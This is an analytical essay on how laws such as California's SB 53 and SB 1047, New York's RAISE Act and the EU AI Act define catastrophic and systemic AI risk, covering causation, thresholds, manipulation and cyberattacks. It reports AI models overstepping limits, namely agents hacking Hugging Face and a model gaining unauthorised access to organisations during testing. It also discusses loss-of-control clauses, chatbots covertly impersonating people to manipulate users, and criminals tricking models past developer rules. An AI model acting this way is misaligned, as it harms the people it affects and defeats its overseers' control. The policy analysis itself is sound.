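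Under the simplest legal test of causation, the "but-for" test, a model caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used a version of this test in 2023. Its first safety framework defined a catastrophe as devastation "directly caused by an AI model and wouldn't have occurred without it" (quoted in Kasirzadeh, 2024, *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*). Under SB 53, the test is instead whether the developer's actions will "materially contribute" to the harm.

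Suppose two groups want to make a nerve agent. The first is stuck on one step for two years, until it learns from a model how to do it. The second could complete every step on its own in ten months, but with a model's help it takes six. Each group then carries out an attack that kills 200 people.

The model is a but-for cause of the first group's attack, which would not have happened without the missing step. Whether it is a but-for cause of the second group's attack depends on how one describes the harm, since an attack would have happened anyway, but not on that day or with those victims. The but-for test also gives a strange result if the first group could have got the missing step from any of three rival models. Removing any one model would not have prevented the attack, so under the test, none of the three developers caused it.

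A contribution can be material without being necessary. In English law the idea goes back to *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), in which a steelworker developed a lung disease after breathing dust from two sources, only one of which was his employer's fault. He won without having to prove that he would have stayed healthy breathing only the other dust. American courts are not bound by that case, and SB 53 does not define material contribution. On an ordinary reading, though, a model that supplies the missing step contributes materially even if a rival would have supplied it too. Whether a model that only saves time does so depends on how much time it saves. Saving four months out of ten is probably material, but saving an afternoon is not. Because the harm comes from a chemical weapon, the help must also be expert-level.

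Saving time can matter a good deal, because a group that works faster can make more attempts before the police find it. Anterola and colleagues separate the harm that would occur without AI from the additional harm that AI enables. If the model raises the second group's chance of success from 10% to 15%, expected deaths rise from 20 to 30, and the model accounts for ten of them. SB 53 does not subtract the harm that would occur anyway. It counts all 200 deaths once the model's contribution is material, provided that the risk is also foreseeable and material. Counting every death suits a duty to assess and disclose better than a ban, since most of the expected harm would remain without the model.

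New York's first version was much stricter about causation when a human carried out the attack. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have attributed such harm to a developer only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in the harm, the attacker's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated that conduct. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* correctly notes that California's standard is broader because it lacks these conditions, but its summary of them reverses the last one.

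A model that supplied the missing step in an attack would probably be a substantial factor in it. Showing that a mass-casualty attack was a probable consequence of releasing the model would be much harder. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that a few will want to kill people and still think it unlikely that any will succeed. If "probable" means more likely than not, even a 20% chance that the model enables such an attack would not be enough. That standard is far too strict for a law on catastrophes, because most catastrophes are improbable.

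The strict wording made more sense in that version, which also banned developers from deploying a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation. New York later dropped the ban and the three conditions. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the text from the New York State Assembly (2026), a developer can still argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for the harm.

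Kasirzadeh raises two further problems with tests of direct causation. Several models that are each below a company's risk threshold might exceed it together, and AI might contribute to a catastrophe through a long chain of events, for example by setting off an international arms race. "Materially contribute" is broad enough to cover some indirect causes, but the routes to harm listed in SB 53 exclude an arms race. The phrase may also not cover harm to which many models each contribute slightly. If attackers used ten models for a tenth of the work each, every developer could argue that its own contribution was immaterial.

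### Who must foresee the harm, and when

SB 53 does not specify who has to be able to foresee a catastrophic risk. If only the developer's actual knowledge counted, companies would have an incentive not to look for such risks. The reasonable-person standard from negligence law removes that incentive. A reasonable developer of frontier models would run the tests that its competitors run and read published research on how people misuse models. It would have to foresee the kind of attack, but not the exact method.

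A risk can become foreseeable after release. Suppose a developer assesses a model in January, finds no way around its safeguards, and releases it. In June, outside researchers publish a simple method for removing them. The January assessment was reasonable, but keeping the model available in June poses a risk that the developer can now foresee. A developer that sells access to the model can add safeguards or withdraw it, but one that has published the parameters cannot get them back.

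The Act's duties follow a different timetable. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, and must review its safety framework at least once a year. The discovery in June would not by itself require a new public summary. But the developer's own framework might require a new assessment sooner, and the Act requires the developer to follow that framework.

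Employees often notice dangers before their company acknowledges them. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, argues that a whistleblower would have to show that a risk was foreseeable and material, and that a good-faith belief would not be enough. She calls the standard "difficult to prove, arbitrary and ambiguous" and asks whether it covers human error or design flaws. This somewhat overstates the burden, because the Act protects an employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses such a danger, and a reasonable belief can be wrong. But an engineer who has found a serious flaw may not know whether it could hurt five people or 500. Luskin notes that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the 2008 crisis, protects whistleblowers regardless of how much money is at stake.

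### Are the numbers arbitrary?

Kasirzadeh argues that thresholds for catastrophe lack a rigorous justification. Anthropic's 2023 framework gave "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" as examples. She asks why a company should choose 10,000 deaths and not 100,000, and who has the authority to decide what a human life is worth. Interested parties can manipulate a poorly justified threshold. For example, a developer could argue for a higher death threshold so that its system falls into a lower risk class with fewer safeguards. She proposes that international groups of AI researchers, economists, ethicists and policymakers work out the reasons for the thresholds and decide how often to review them.

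The usual reply is that every fixed threshold is partly arbitrary. Driving at 66 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 65, but a speed limit has to be a specific number so that drivers can obey it. Likewise, a fixed threshold lets companies know their duties and makes it harder for a regulator to treat similar companies differently.

This explains why California chose 50 deaths rather than 55, but not why it chose 50 when Anthropic had chosen thousands. The better explanation for a gap that large is that the thresholds serve different purposes. A company deciding whether to hold back its most advanced model may reasonably wait for a bigger danger than a state that only wants to see a risk assessment.

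The comparison with a speed limit also makes the threshold seem easier to apply than it is. A driver can check a speedometer, but a developer's estimate of the deaths from a possible attack might range from five to 5,000. The exact threshold matters more after a disaster, when someone can count the dead.

SB 53's history suggests that the wording around a number is easier to manipulate than the number itself. The death threshold became stricter, falling from 100 to 50, while the trade groups won several changes to the wording. Voters can easily understand a lower number, but the effect of "single incident" is much less obvious. Better reasons for the numbers would therefore solve only part of the problem that Kasirzadeh describes.

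### Discrimination, manipulation and political harm

Many harms from AI do not involve 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that SB 53 focuses on catastrophes rather than "more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns". Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the law's definition of catastrophic risk relatively broad, but says it covers only specific types of risk and has a high threshold. A model that rejected a million qualified job applicants because of their race could do immense harm without coming near that threshold.

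Legislators knew about such harms. The September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection discusses deepfakes intended to influence elections and studies that found chatbots can be more persuasive than people. It also describes a secret experiment on Reddit in which chatbots posed as people and tried to change users' minds. One claimed to be a Black man and criticised the Black Lives Matter movement. The committee warned that such exploitation, at scale, could undermine democratic institutions. None of this would count as a catastrophic risk under the bill the committee was analysing.

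Defenders of the narrow definition reply that other laws deal with these harms. Under both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, developers' duties are additional to those under other laws. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* mentions that New York has also passed rules on chatbots and on disclosing synthetic media. A narrow definition also leaves cities and counties more room to regulate, because SB 53 bars them from adopting new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

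The reply works well for discrimination because employers and landlords already have to obey civil rights law, whether or not they use AI, and a single rejected applicant can sue. Adding discrimination to SB 53 would require a threshold, and it is hard to see how much discrimination would be equivalent to 50 deaths. Regulators would do better to examine how a particular employer uses a model to make decisions.

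The reply is much less convincing for political manipulation. A disclosure rule may require a campaign to label a fake video, but it does little about a chatbot that identifies itself as AI and gradually moves millions of users towards one party. Much of what the chatbot says might be lawful opinion, and no single voter would have suffered a loss worth suing over. The company could test its model thoroughly for every catastrophic risk in SB 53 without checking for this effect.

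## Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The most demanding duties for AI models in the EU's AI Act concern "systemic risk". The Act defines this term without specifying a number of deaths or a sum of money, and relies on open phrases such as "significant impact", which companies and regulators have to interpret. For example, a company whose chatbot gradually moves millions of users towards one political party would probably have to assess that effect, at least if the chatbot runs on one of the most advanced models.

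### The wording of Article 3(65)

Article 3(65), in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets four conditions for a systemic risk.

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
- It has a "significant impact on the Union market".
- That impact comes from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
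- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the companies that build products on a model.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. Suppose that today only the best model can plan an attack on a water system, and that in two years anyone can download a model that does it equally well. On a strict reading, the risk is then no longer specific to high-impact capabilities, so it stops being systemic even though more people can carry out the attack. SB 53 avoids this problem, at least for information, because it does not count an answer as public if people can get it only from other foundation models. One argument for the European wording is that a single developer's precautions achieve little once dozens of other models can do the same thing.

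The reference to the market reflects the Act's purpose, which includes improving "the functioning of the internal market" (Article 1, ETO Agora text). A pandemic in Europe would affect that market, but a chemical attack that killed 5,000 people in Brazil might not. SB 53, by contrast, has no condition about where the victims live.

A model presumably cannot pose a systemic risk through its reach alone, because a risk in the Act's sense requires some possible harm. The third condition would allow it if read literally.

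The condition about the value chain best fits a fault that spreads from one model into thousands of products, such as a hidden security flaw. It fits much less well when a terrorist uses a single chatbot account to learn how to make a nerve agent, since nothing spreads from company to company. Regulators clearly want to include such attacks, so they have to read the condition loosely.

### Which models the rules cover

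Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, according to a recital on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. These rules can apply only to general-purpose models. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines use 10<sup>23</sup> training operations as an indication that a model is general-purpose. But PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes an exception for models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. By the same reasoning, a specialised model that designs viruses might pose no systemic risk in the legal sense, however dangerous it was. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has a similar gap.

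A general-purpose model comes under the systemic-risk rules if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. PPC Land notes that providers can usually predict this because they allocate computing resources before a large training run.

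The provider bears the burden of proof and can contest the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a model on poor data, and the model does no better than rivals from two years earlier. The company could submit test results to argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Good safeguards would presumably not be enough, because the argument has to be about capabilities. Article 52 also describes such cases as exceptional.

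The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold but is as capable or influential as those above it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII include test results, the size of the model and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 businesses in the EU are registered users, so a popular chatbot could qualify even if its training used fairly little computation. However, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an internal document gave further work on the designation criteria low priority, so computation will probably decide most cases for now.

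The threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, is becoming outdated. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years. Most of those would not match the best models of the day, so the presumption would cover many models that fall outside the Act's definition. The Commission can raise the threshold or add other indicators without a new law, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. Bertuzzi (2026) reported that as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, although he expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months.

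### Four risks that every signatory must assess

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory has to assess. The table compares them with the routes to harm in SB 53.

| | SB 53 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | Expert-level help with a weapon | Help that makes attacks significantly easier or more harmful; also accidents |
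| Cyberattacks | Only attacks without meaningful human supervision | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks, with or without supervision |
| Loss of control | The model evades its developer's or user's control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model |
| Manipulation | Not covered | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers |
| Murder, assault, extortion and theft by an unsupervised model | Covered | Not named |
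| Severity line | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | None |

A signatory must also look for systemic risks that the Code does not name. It starts with the types of harm in Article 3(65) and draws on a long list of examples, including major accidents, economic security, concentration of power and "non-human welfare". It then considers features that make a risk more likely to be systemic, such as whether the harm would happen quickly, set off other harms or be hard to reverse. A signatory that finds its model could help make a dictatorship permanent would therefore have to ask whether the risk is systemic, which SB 53 does not require.

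Companies do not have to sign the Code, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may show compliance by other appropriate methods. A company that uses other methods has no agreed list of risks to start from. Signing doesn't guarantee compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, explains that only formal European standards create a presumption of conformity, and that the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

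### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

The Code requires a signatory to define "tiers" for each of the four named risks. A tier is a measurable level, usually of capability, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. For cyberattacks, a company might set the lowest tier at the ability to exploit known flaws, the next at the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws, and the highest at the ability to carry out a whole attack on a well-defended network. It then has to explain which safeguards each tier requires and why they make the risk acceptable.

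The decision must include a safety margin, because tests may miss some of a model's capabilities, the model may improve later, and people may get around its safeguards. If the model in this example completed eight of the ten steps of an attack, a cautious company would already apply the safeguards for the highest tier. If the company judges a risk unacceptable, it must not proceed until it has reduced the risk, which can mean delaying the model's release or withdrawing it. The company must also send the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies its decision and describes the conditions that would invalidate that justification.

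But the Code does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so companies still have to set the thresholds that the Act leaves out. Signatories must estimate probability and severity, and may express the result as a word such as "moderate". Two companies with equally dangerous models could choose different risk tiers and reach opposite decisions.

### Manipulation and medical errors

The Code's description of harmful manipulation does not require deaths or financial losses, and the chatbot that favours one party fits it fairly well. The chatbot influences a large population through long conversations, which the Code mentions specifically, and its users do not notice the influence.

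The Code refers to "strategic distortion", which clearly covers a slant that a political party pays for, but may not cover one that arises by accident from the training data, even though the effect on voters is the same. In that case, the company might have to consider the accidental slant under the general search for systemic risks, where "democratic processes" is one of the examples.

Measuring the risk is harder. The company could have volunteers discuss politics with the model for a month and compare their views with those of a control group. It would then have to decide how large a shift is acceptable, such as two percentage points or five, because neither the Act nor the Code provides a figure. It also isn't clear that the company should aim for a low persuasiveness score, since a model that can talk people out of voting can probably also persuade them to get vaccinated.

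The definition is vaguer about the medical model that gives 200 patients a wrong dose in one afternoon. This harm to public health is foreseeable, and it can spread through the value chain if a software company has built the model into products for hundreds of hospitals. It is less clear whether the risk is "specific" to high-impact capabilities. A weaker model would make more dosing errors, which suggests that it is not. But hospitals might trust only a very capable model to work without supervision, in which case patients are at risk because of its capabilities. The Code lists poor reliability and inappropriate use as possible sources of systemic risk, which slightly favours the second reading, but a company could defend either.

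This question may eventually matter less because the Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems. These systems include safety components of medical devices, and the dosing software could well qualify as one. According to Mayer Brown, the rules apply to such products only from 2 August 2028.

### Open standards and numerical rules

Lawyers call a requirement like "significant impact" a standard and one like "more than 50 deaths" a rule. The main argument for a standard is that it can cover harms nobody foresaw when writing the law. The Code's examples include major accidents, for instance, which could cover the wildfire that SB 53 leaves out. A standard is also harder to evade in some ways. Without a $1 billion threshold, splitting a $1.5 billion fraud into ten incidents has no obvious benefit.

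The drawback is uncertainty. A company that misjudges what is "significant" may face a large fine, and a cautious one may spend money assessing risks that the regulator does not care about. Even the Code's more routine provisions need interpretation, and a phrase as broad as "society as a whole" will need more. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is entirely about who inside a company should be responsible for systemic risk. It examines the wording, context and purpose of the provisions and ends with recommendations and a checklist.

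In many areas of law, court decisions gradually make a standard more precise. That may not happen here, because there are few providers and, hopefully, very few catastrophes for courts to rule on. Most of the precision will have to come from official guidance, and the more detailed that guidance becomes, the more it will resemble a set of rules.

Numerical harm thresholds also provide less certainty than they seem to, since a developer often cannot tell before release whether a possible attack would cross SB 53's threshold. Compute thresholds are more predictable, but they quickly become outdated as technology improves.

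One possible compromise is to set a threshold for severity, as the Act does for computation. Legislators could presume that a foreseeable risk of more than, say, 1,000 deaths is systemic, and use the open definition for all other risks. Companies would know that they had to assess the clearest cases, and they could not ignore manipulation just because it causes no deaths.

Whichever approach legislators choose, someone has to check what companies report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computation and test results. Verification is especially important under an open standard, because a company that interprets "systemic" narrowly can leave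 a risk out of its report.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit.

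The Commission first used its powers in August, when it asked leading developers for information about security, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Its most important cases so far concern OpenAI, whose agents hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic, whose model gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Both companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin (2026) reported in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November, according to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed. By 6 December it was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing'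 OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk systems and banned apps that create non-consensual sexual images, but none of the changes that Mayer Brown lists affects the definition of systemic risk. The guidelines on general-purpose models date from 18 July 2025, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), and Orrick expected them to evolve. Mayer Brown gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, but this may be a mistake, since in August 2025 Orrick was already comparing the final version with an earlier draft.

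The investigations may depend more on what counts as a general-purpose model than on which risks count as systemic. Article 3(63) excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Some lawyers therefore think that the Act does not apply. Stanciuc reports the opposing view that the incidents could reveal a failure to assess risks during internal research. The guidelines give this view some support because they treat a model as the same model from its first large training run onwards, as Freshfields explains. The tests might therefore count as part of a model's life if the company later sells the model it was testing, or if it was testing a version of one already on sale.

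SB 53 explicitly covers risks from a model's development and internal use, so a California developer could not rely on such an exemption. If the lawyers are right, the EU has the broader definition of harm, but a company could keep a dangerous model in-house for months before that definition applied.

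## When an AI-enabled cyberattack counts as a catastrophe

The legal definitions disagree more about cyberattacks than about any other kind of harm. A threshold like California's, of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, is easiest to apply to a disaster that causes visible deaths and destruction in one place. Cyberattacks rarely fit that description because their costs fall on many victims at once, the deaths they cause look like ordinary deaths, and attackers can use the same flaw thousands of times.

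An FBI alert reproduced in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) describes attackers who compromised a cloud backup service and then tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers. Suppose they had got into 2,250 companies and destroyed $500,000 of property at each. The total damage would be $1.125 billion, which exceeds the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53, although no single company would have suffered a catastrophe. If the service had had only 1,900 customers, the same attack would have caused $950 million in damage and fallen below the threshold.

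Deaths are even harder to count. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) studied ransomware attacks on American hospitals, in which criminals lock the computers and demand payment. It estimated that between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, died as a result from 2016 to 2021. The range includes 50, but it covers six years of separate attacks, and researchers could find the deaths only by comparing mortality at attacked hospitals with mortality elsewhere. Officials rarely link a particular death to an attack. One exception followed the 2024 attack on the laboratory company Synnovis, when a London hospital trust found that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to a patient's death.

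Attacks also make each other worse, because victims need the same specialists to help them recover. A definition based on each incident separately leaves out this added harm. Satter (2026) reported in *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* that the head of a recovery team at the Israeli company Sygnia realised at the end of October that the team had reached its limit. A company that could have recovered in three days might now wait a week for help.

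### Two definitions of critical infrastructure

Legislators can avoid some of these problems by focusing on what an attack hits. Since 2001, American law has defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a debilitating impact on national security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The EU's AI Act uses the definition in a 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities, which covers any asset, facility, equipment, network or system, or part of one, that is necessary to provide an essential service.

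The American definition of critical infrastructure depends on how bad the loss of a system would be, while the European one depends on what the system is for. A pumping station that supplies a town of 20,000 people could therefore be critical infrastructure in Europe. Its loss would hardly debilitate the United States, although the American government lists water among its 16 critical infrastructure sectors. States can set a lower threshold, as a bill in the Maryland General Assembly would by also covering systems vital to the state or a county.

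The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed, defined infrastructure as critical if its loss would have a debilitating effect "in the state". An attack that cut off New York's electricity might therefore not have counted. The bill would also have required developers to consider whether shutting down a model could itself disrupt critical infrastructure, as it might if hospitals had come to depend on the model.

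### Power, water and hospitals

Infrastructure needs separate treatment mainly because of cascading failure, in which the loss of one system disables others that depend on it. Suppose an attack cuts off the electricity in an American city of a million people. Hospitals switch to generators and there is little visible disruption at first, but most of the water company's pumps have stopped and the city is relying on the water in its elevated tanks.

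After a day, the tanks are empty and fire hydrants no longer work. The hospitals still have electricity, but they can't sterilise instruments or flush toilets. They also struggle to provide dialysis, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed and uses more than 100 litres of water per session. They start to move patients, but the nearest hospitals depend on the same pumps.

At American rates, about 1,600 people in the city need dialysis, usually three times a week. Most go to clinics that have no generator. By the fourth day of the power outage, nearly all of them have missed a session. If the outage lasts a week and 4% of the 1,600 die, the 64 deaths would exceed the threshold in SB 53, even though nobody attacked a hospital or clinic.

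The 4% and the size of the tanks are assumptions, but the first step in this chain of events has happened before. When a blackout hit the north-eastern United States and Ontario in August 2003, Cleveland and Detroit lost water pressure because their pumps had no power.

In a cascade, the harm grows unevenly with the length of the outage. Twelve hours without power might kill almost nobody in this city, while a week could kill dozens of people among dialysis patients alone. The difference depends on tanks, generators and fuel deliveries that an AI developer knows nothing about.

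A legislator could instead define the harm by the service lost, for example by covering any attack that leaves 500,000 people without electricity or water for more than 48 hours. Officials would know within two days whether an attack met this definition. Establishing the number of deaths takes much longer, as it did after the Iberian blackout of 2025. The developer would still have to estimate how long an outage might last, but not how many patients would die.

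### The cyber clauses of SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047 applied to a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting," one or more cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. SB 53 covers a model that engages in a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", according to the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). It doesn't mention infrastructure.

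| Attack | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| People use a model's precise instructions to attack a power grid | Covered | Not covered |
| People use a model's precise instructions to attack a car factory | Only as a harm of "comparable severity" | Not covered |
| An unsupervised model attacks a power grid | Covered | Covered |
| An unsupervised model attacks a car factory | Covered if a human who did the same would commit a crime | Covered |

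SB 53 covers a broader range of targets, so it doesn't matter whether a car factory, for example, counts as critical infrastructure. But it is much narrower about who carries out the attack.

The phrase "precise instructions" was added to SB 1047 after the version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed. It makes coverage depend on what information the model gave the attackers. A step-by-step plan for shutting down a particular water company would qualify, but a general explanation of how water companies protect their computers would not. Many cases fall between these two. For example, it is unclear whether a model that only corrected mistakes in the attackers' own plan provided precise instructions.

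The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explained that judges would often consider whether the attackers could have caused the harm anyway. Skilled hackers often could have, so the clause would probably have covered fewer attacks than its wording suggests.

SB 1047 also mentioned human oversight, in its separate clause on crimes, but required only that it be "limited". A person who checked on a model once a day would be providing limited oversight, but it is less clear whether that would count as "no meaningful" oversight under SB 53. Any meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision is enough to exclude an attack under SB 53, because the bill lists the three with "or" after "no". The Future of Privacy Forum shortens the phrase to "without meaningful human intervention", which would cover an attack that a criminal watched closely but never interfered with. SB 53's actual wording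 probably doesn't cover such an attack, because watching closely is a form of oversight.

Neither law defines "cyberattack", so developers have to decide unclear cases for themselves. Shutting down a power station's computers is clearly a cyberattack, and secretly copying a company's records probably is too.

### A human team with an AI model

Suppose one man tells a model to shut down a large city's water supply and leaves it running, while five experienced hackers use the same model for the same purpose, checking its work and correcting its mistakes. The hackers are more likely to succeed. Yet California's SB 53 covers only the man's attack, because his model ran unsupervised, even if both attacks would kill 200 people. New York's law has the same gap because it adopted California's definition.

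Under SB 53, a cyberattack on a power grid would count as a catastrophic risk only if nobody was meaningfully supervising the model. Some descriptions of the law overlook this condition. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives large-scale attacks on power grids or financial systems as an example of a catastrophic risk under SB 53, and lists harmful actions without human oversight separately. Attacks of that kind, with or without oversight, are roughly what SB 1047 covered.

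A court might try to close the gap in two ways. First, it could read "meaningful" oversight as oversight that restrains a model, so that a criminal who encourages the model does not count as providing it. This fits the purpose of the law, but the text refers only to "human" oversight and does not require the human to be responsible or well-intentioned. Second, the court could use the clause on models that evade the control of their developer or user. If criminals trick a model into ignoring its developer's rules, the model has arguably evaded the developer's control. But it seems more natural to say that the criminals have evaded that control and the model is obeying them.

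The gap may be smaller in practice, because testing whether a model could attack a power grid unsupervised requires testing its hacking abilities, and the results also reveal a good deal about how much it could help a team of attackers. The main problem is a model that is too unreliable to carry out an attack alone but very useful to experts. Its developer could find that it can't carry out unsupervised attacks and truthfully report no catastrophic risk from cyberattacks. SB 53 lets developers decide whether their own capability thresholds cover supervised attacks.

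### The case for the narrower clause

One argument for SB 53's wording is that human attackers were dangerous before AI, and a law on AI should cover only what AI adds. Findings from British and American security agencies partly support this. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting with AI tools were new. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US federal cybersecurity agency CISA, likewise explained that the tools don't change attackers' methods or the vulnerabilities they target. But both agencies also found that the tools let attackers work faster and against more targets. If a group that used to attack ten hospitals a year can now attack 500 with the same methods, it puts fifty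 times as many patients at risk.

A better argument is that defenders need the same help as attackers. Security teams look for flaws in their own systems, and a model that can find those flaws for them can also find them for criminals. The British government tested frontier AI systems on its own networks and found hundreds of potential security issues, some critical (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). If the law treated every precise description of a flaw as a step towards catastrophe, developers might make their models refuse such work. This would be a serious objection to SB 1047, with its ban on release, but it is much weaker against a broader version of SB 53, which would still require only assessment and disclosure.

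Supporters can also point out that hacking is already a crime, so the law only needs to deal with attacks for which no human is clearly responsible. But making a nerve agent is also a crime, and SB 53's weapons clause has no oversight condition. It is hard to see why the law should treat 200 deaths from a nerve agent differently from 200 deaths after a cyberattack on a water supply when the victims and the degree of human control are the same.

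The simplest change would be to remove the oversight condition for attacks on critical infrastructure and require expert-level assistance, as the weapons clause does. The definition would then cover a model that helped a team shut down a power grid, but not one that helped a teenager deface a website. It would also exclude most ordinary security work, because the harm would still have to exceed the existing thresholds.

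### Five incidents under three definitions

Past incidents show how much the choice of definition matters. None of the five below is known to have involved a frontier model, so the table treats each as if it had.

NotPetya was malicious software that spread from Ukraine in June 2017 and wiped computers around the world. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, 2018) reported a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in damage. In May 2021, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which supplies almost half the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days and paid a ransom of $4.4 million. There is no generally accepted estimate of the pipeline attack's total cost.

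The attack on Change Healthcare in February 2024 disrupted payments and insurance approvals across American health care. Its owner, UnitedHealth, put its own costs from the attack at about $3.1 billion for the year. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that this cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. An attack in 2025 stopped production at the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates cyber incidents, estimated the cost to the UK at £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), spread over more than 5,000 organisations.

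| Incident | Estimated loss | SB 1047, if attackers had followed a model's precise instructions | SB 53, if a model had acted unsupervised | EU systemic risk, if a frontier model had caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya (2017) | More than $10 billion | Possibly; it closed a terminal at the Port of Los Angeles | Probably, if the wiped computers and data were worth over $1 billion | Probably |
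| Colonial Pipeline (2021) | $4.4 million ransom; no accepted total | Probably not; the pipeline does not serve California | No | Doubtful; the effects were mostly American |
| Change Healthcare (2024) | $3.1 billion | Probably | Doubtful; mostly response costs and lost business | Doubtful; the effects were mostly American |
| CrowdStrike (2024) | $5.4 billion | No; it was not an attack | No; it was neither an attack nor a listed crime | Probably |
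| Jaguar Land Rover (2025) | $2.5 billion | Probably not; the factories are not infrastructure for California | Doubtful; mostly lost production | Possibly; a factory in Slovakia also stopped |

If people had supervised the model, every entry in the SB 53 column would be "No". If the model had acted alone, SB 1047's clause on crimes might have covered Jaguar Land Rover as well, since that clause has no infrastructure requirement.

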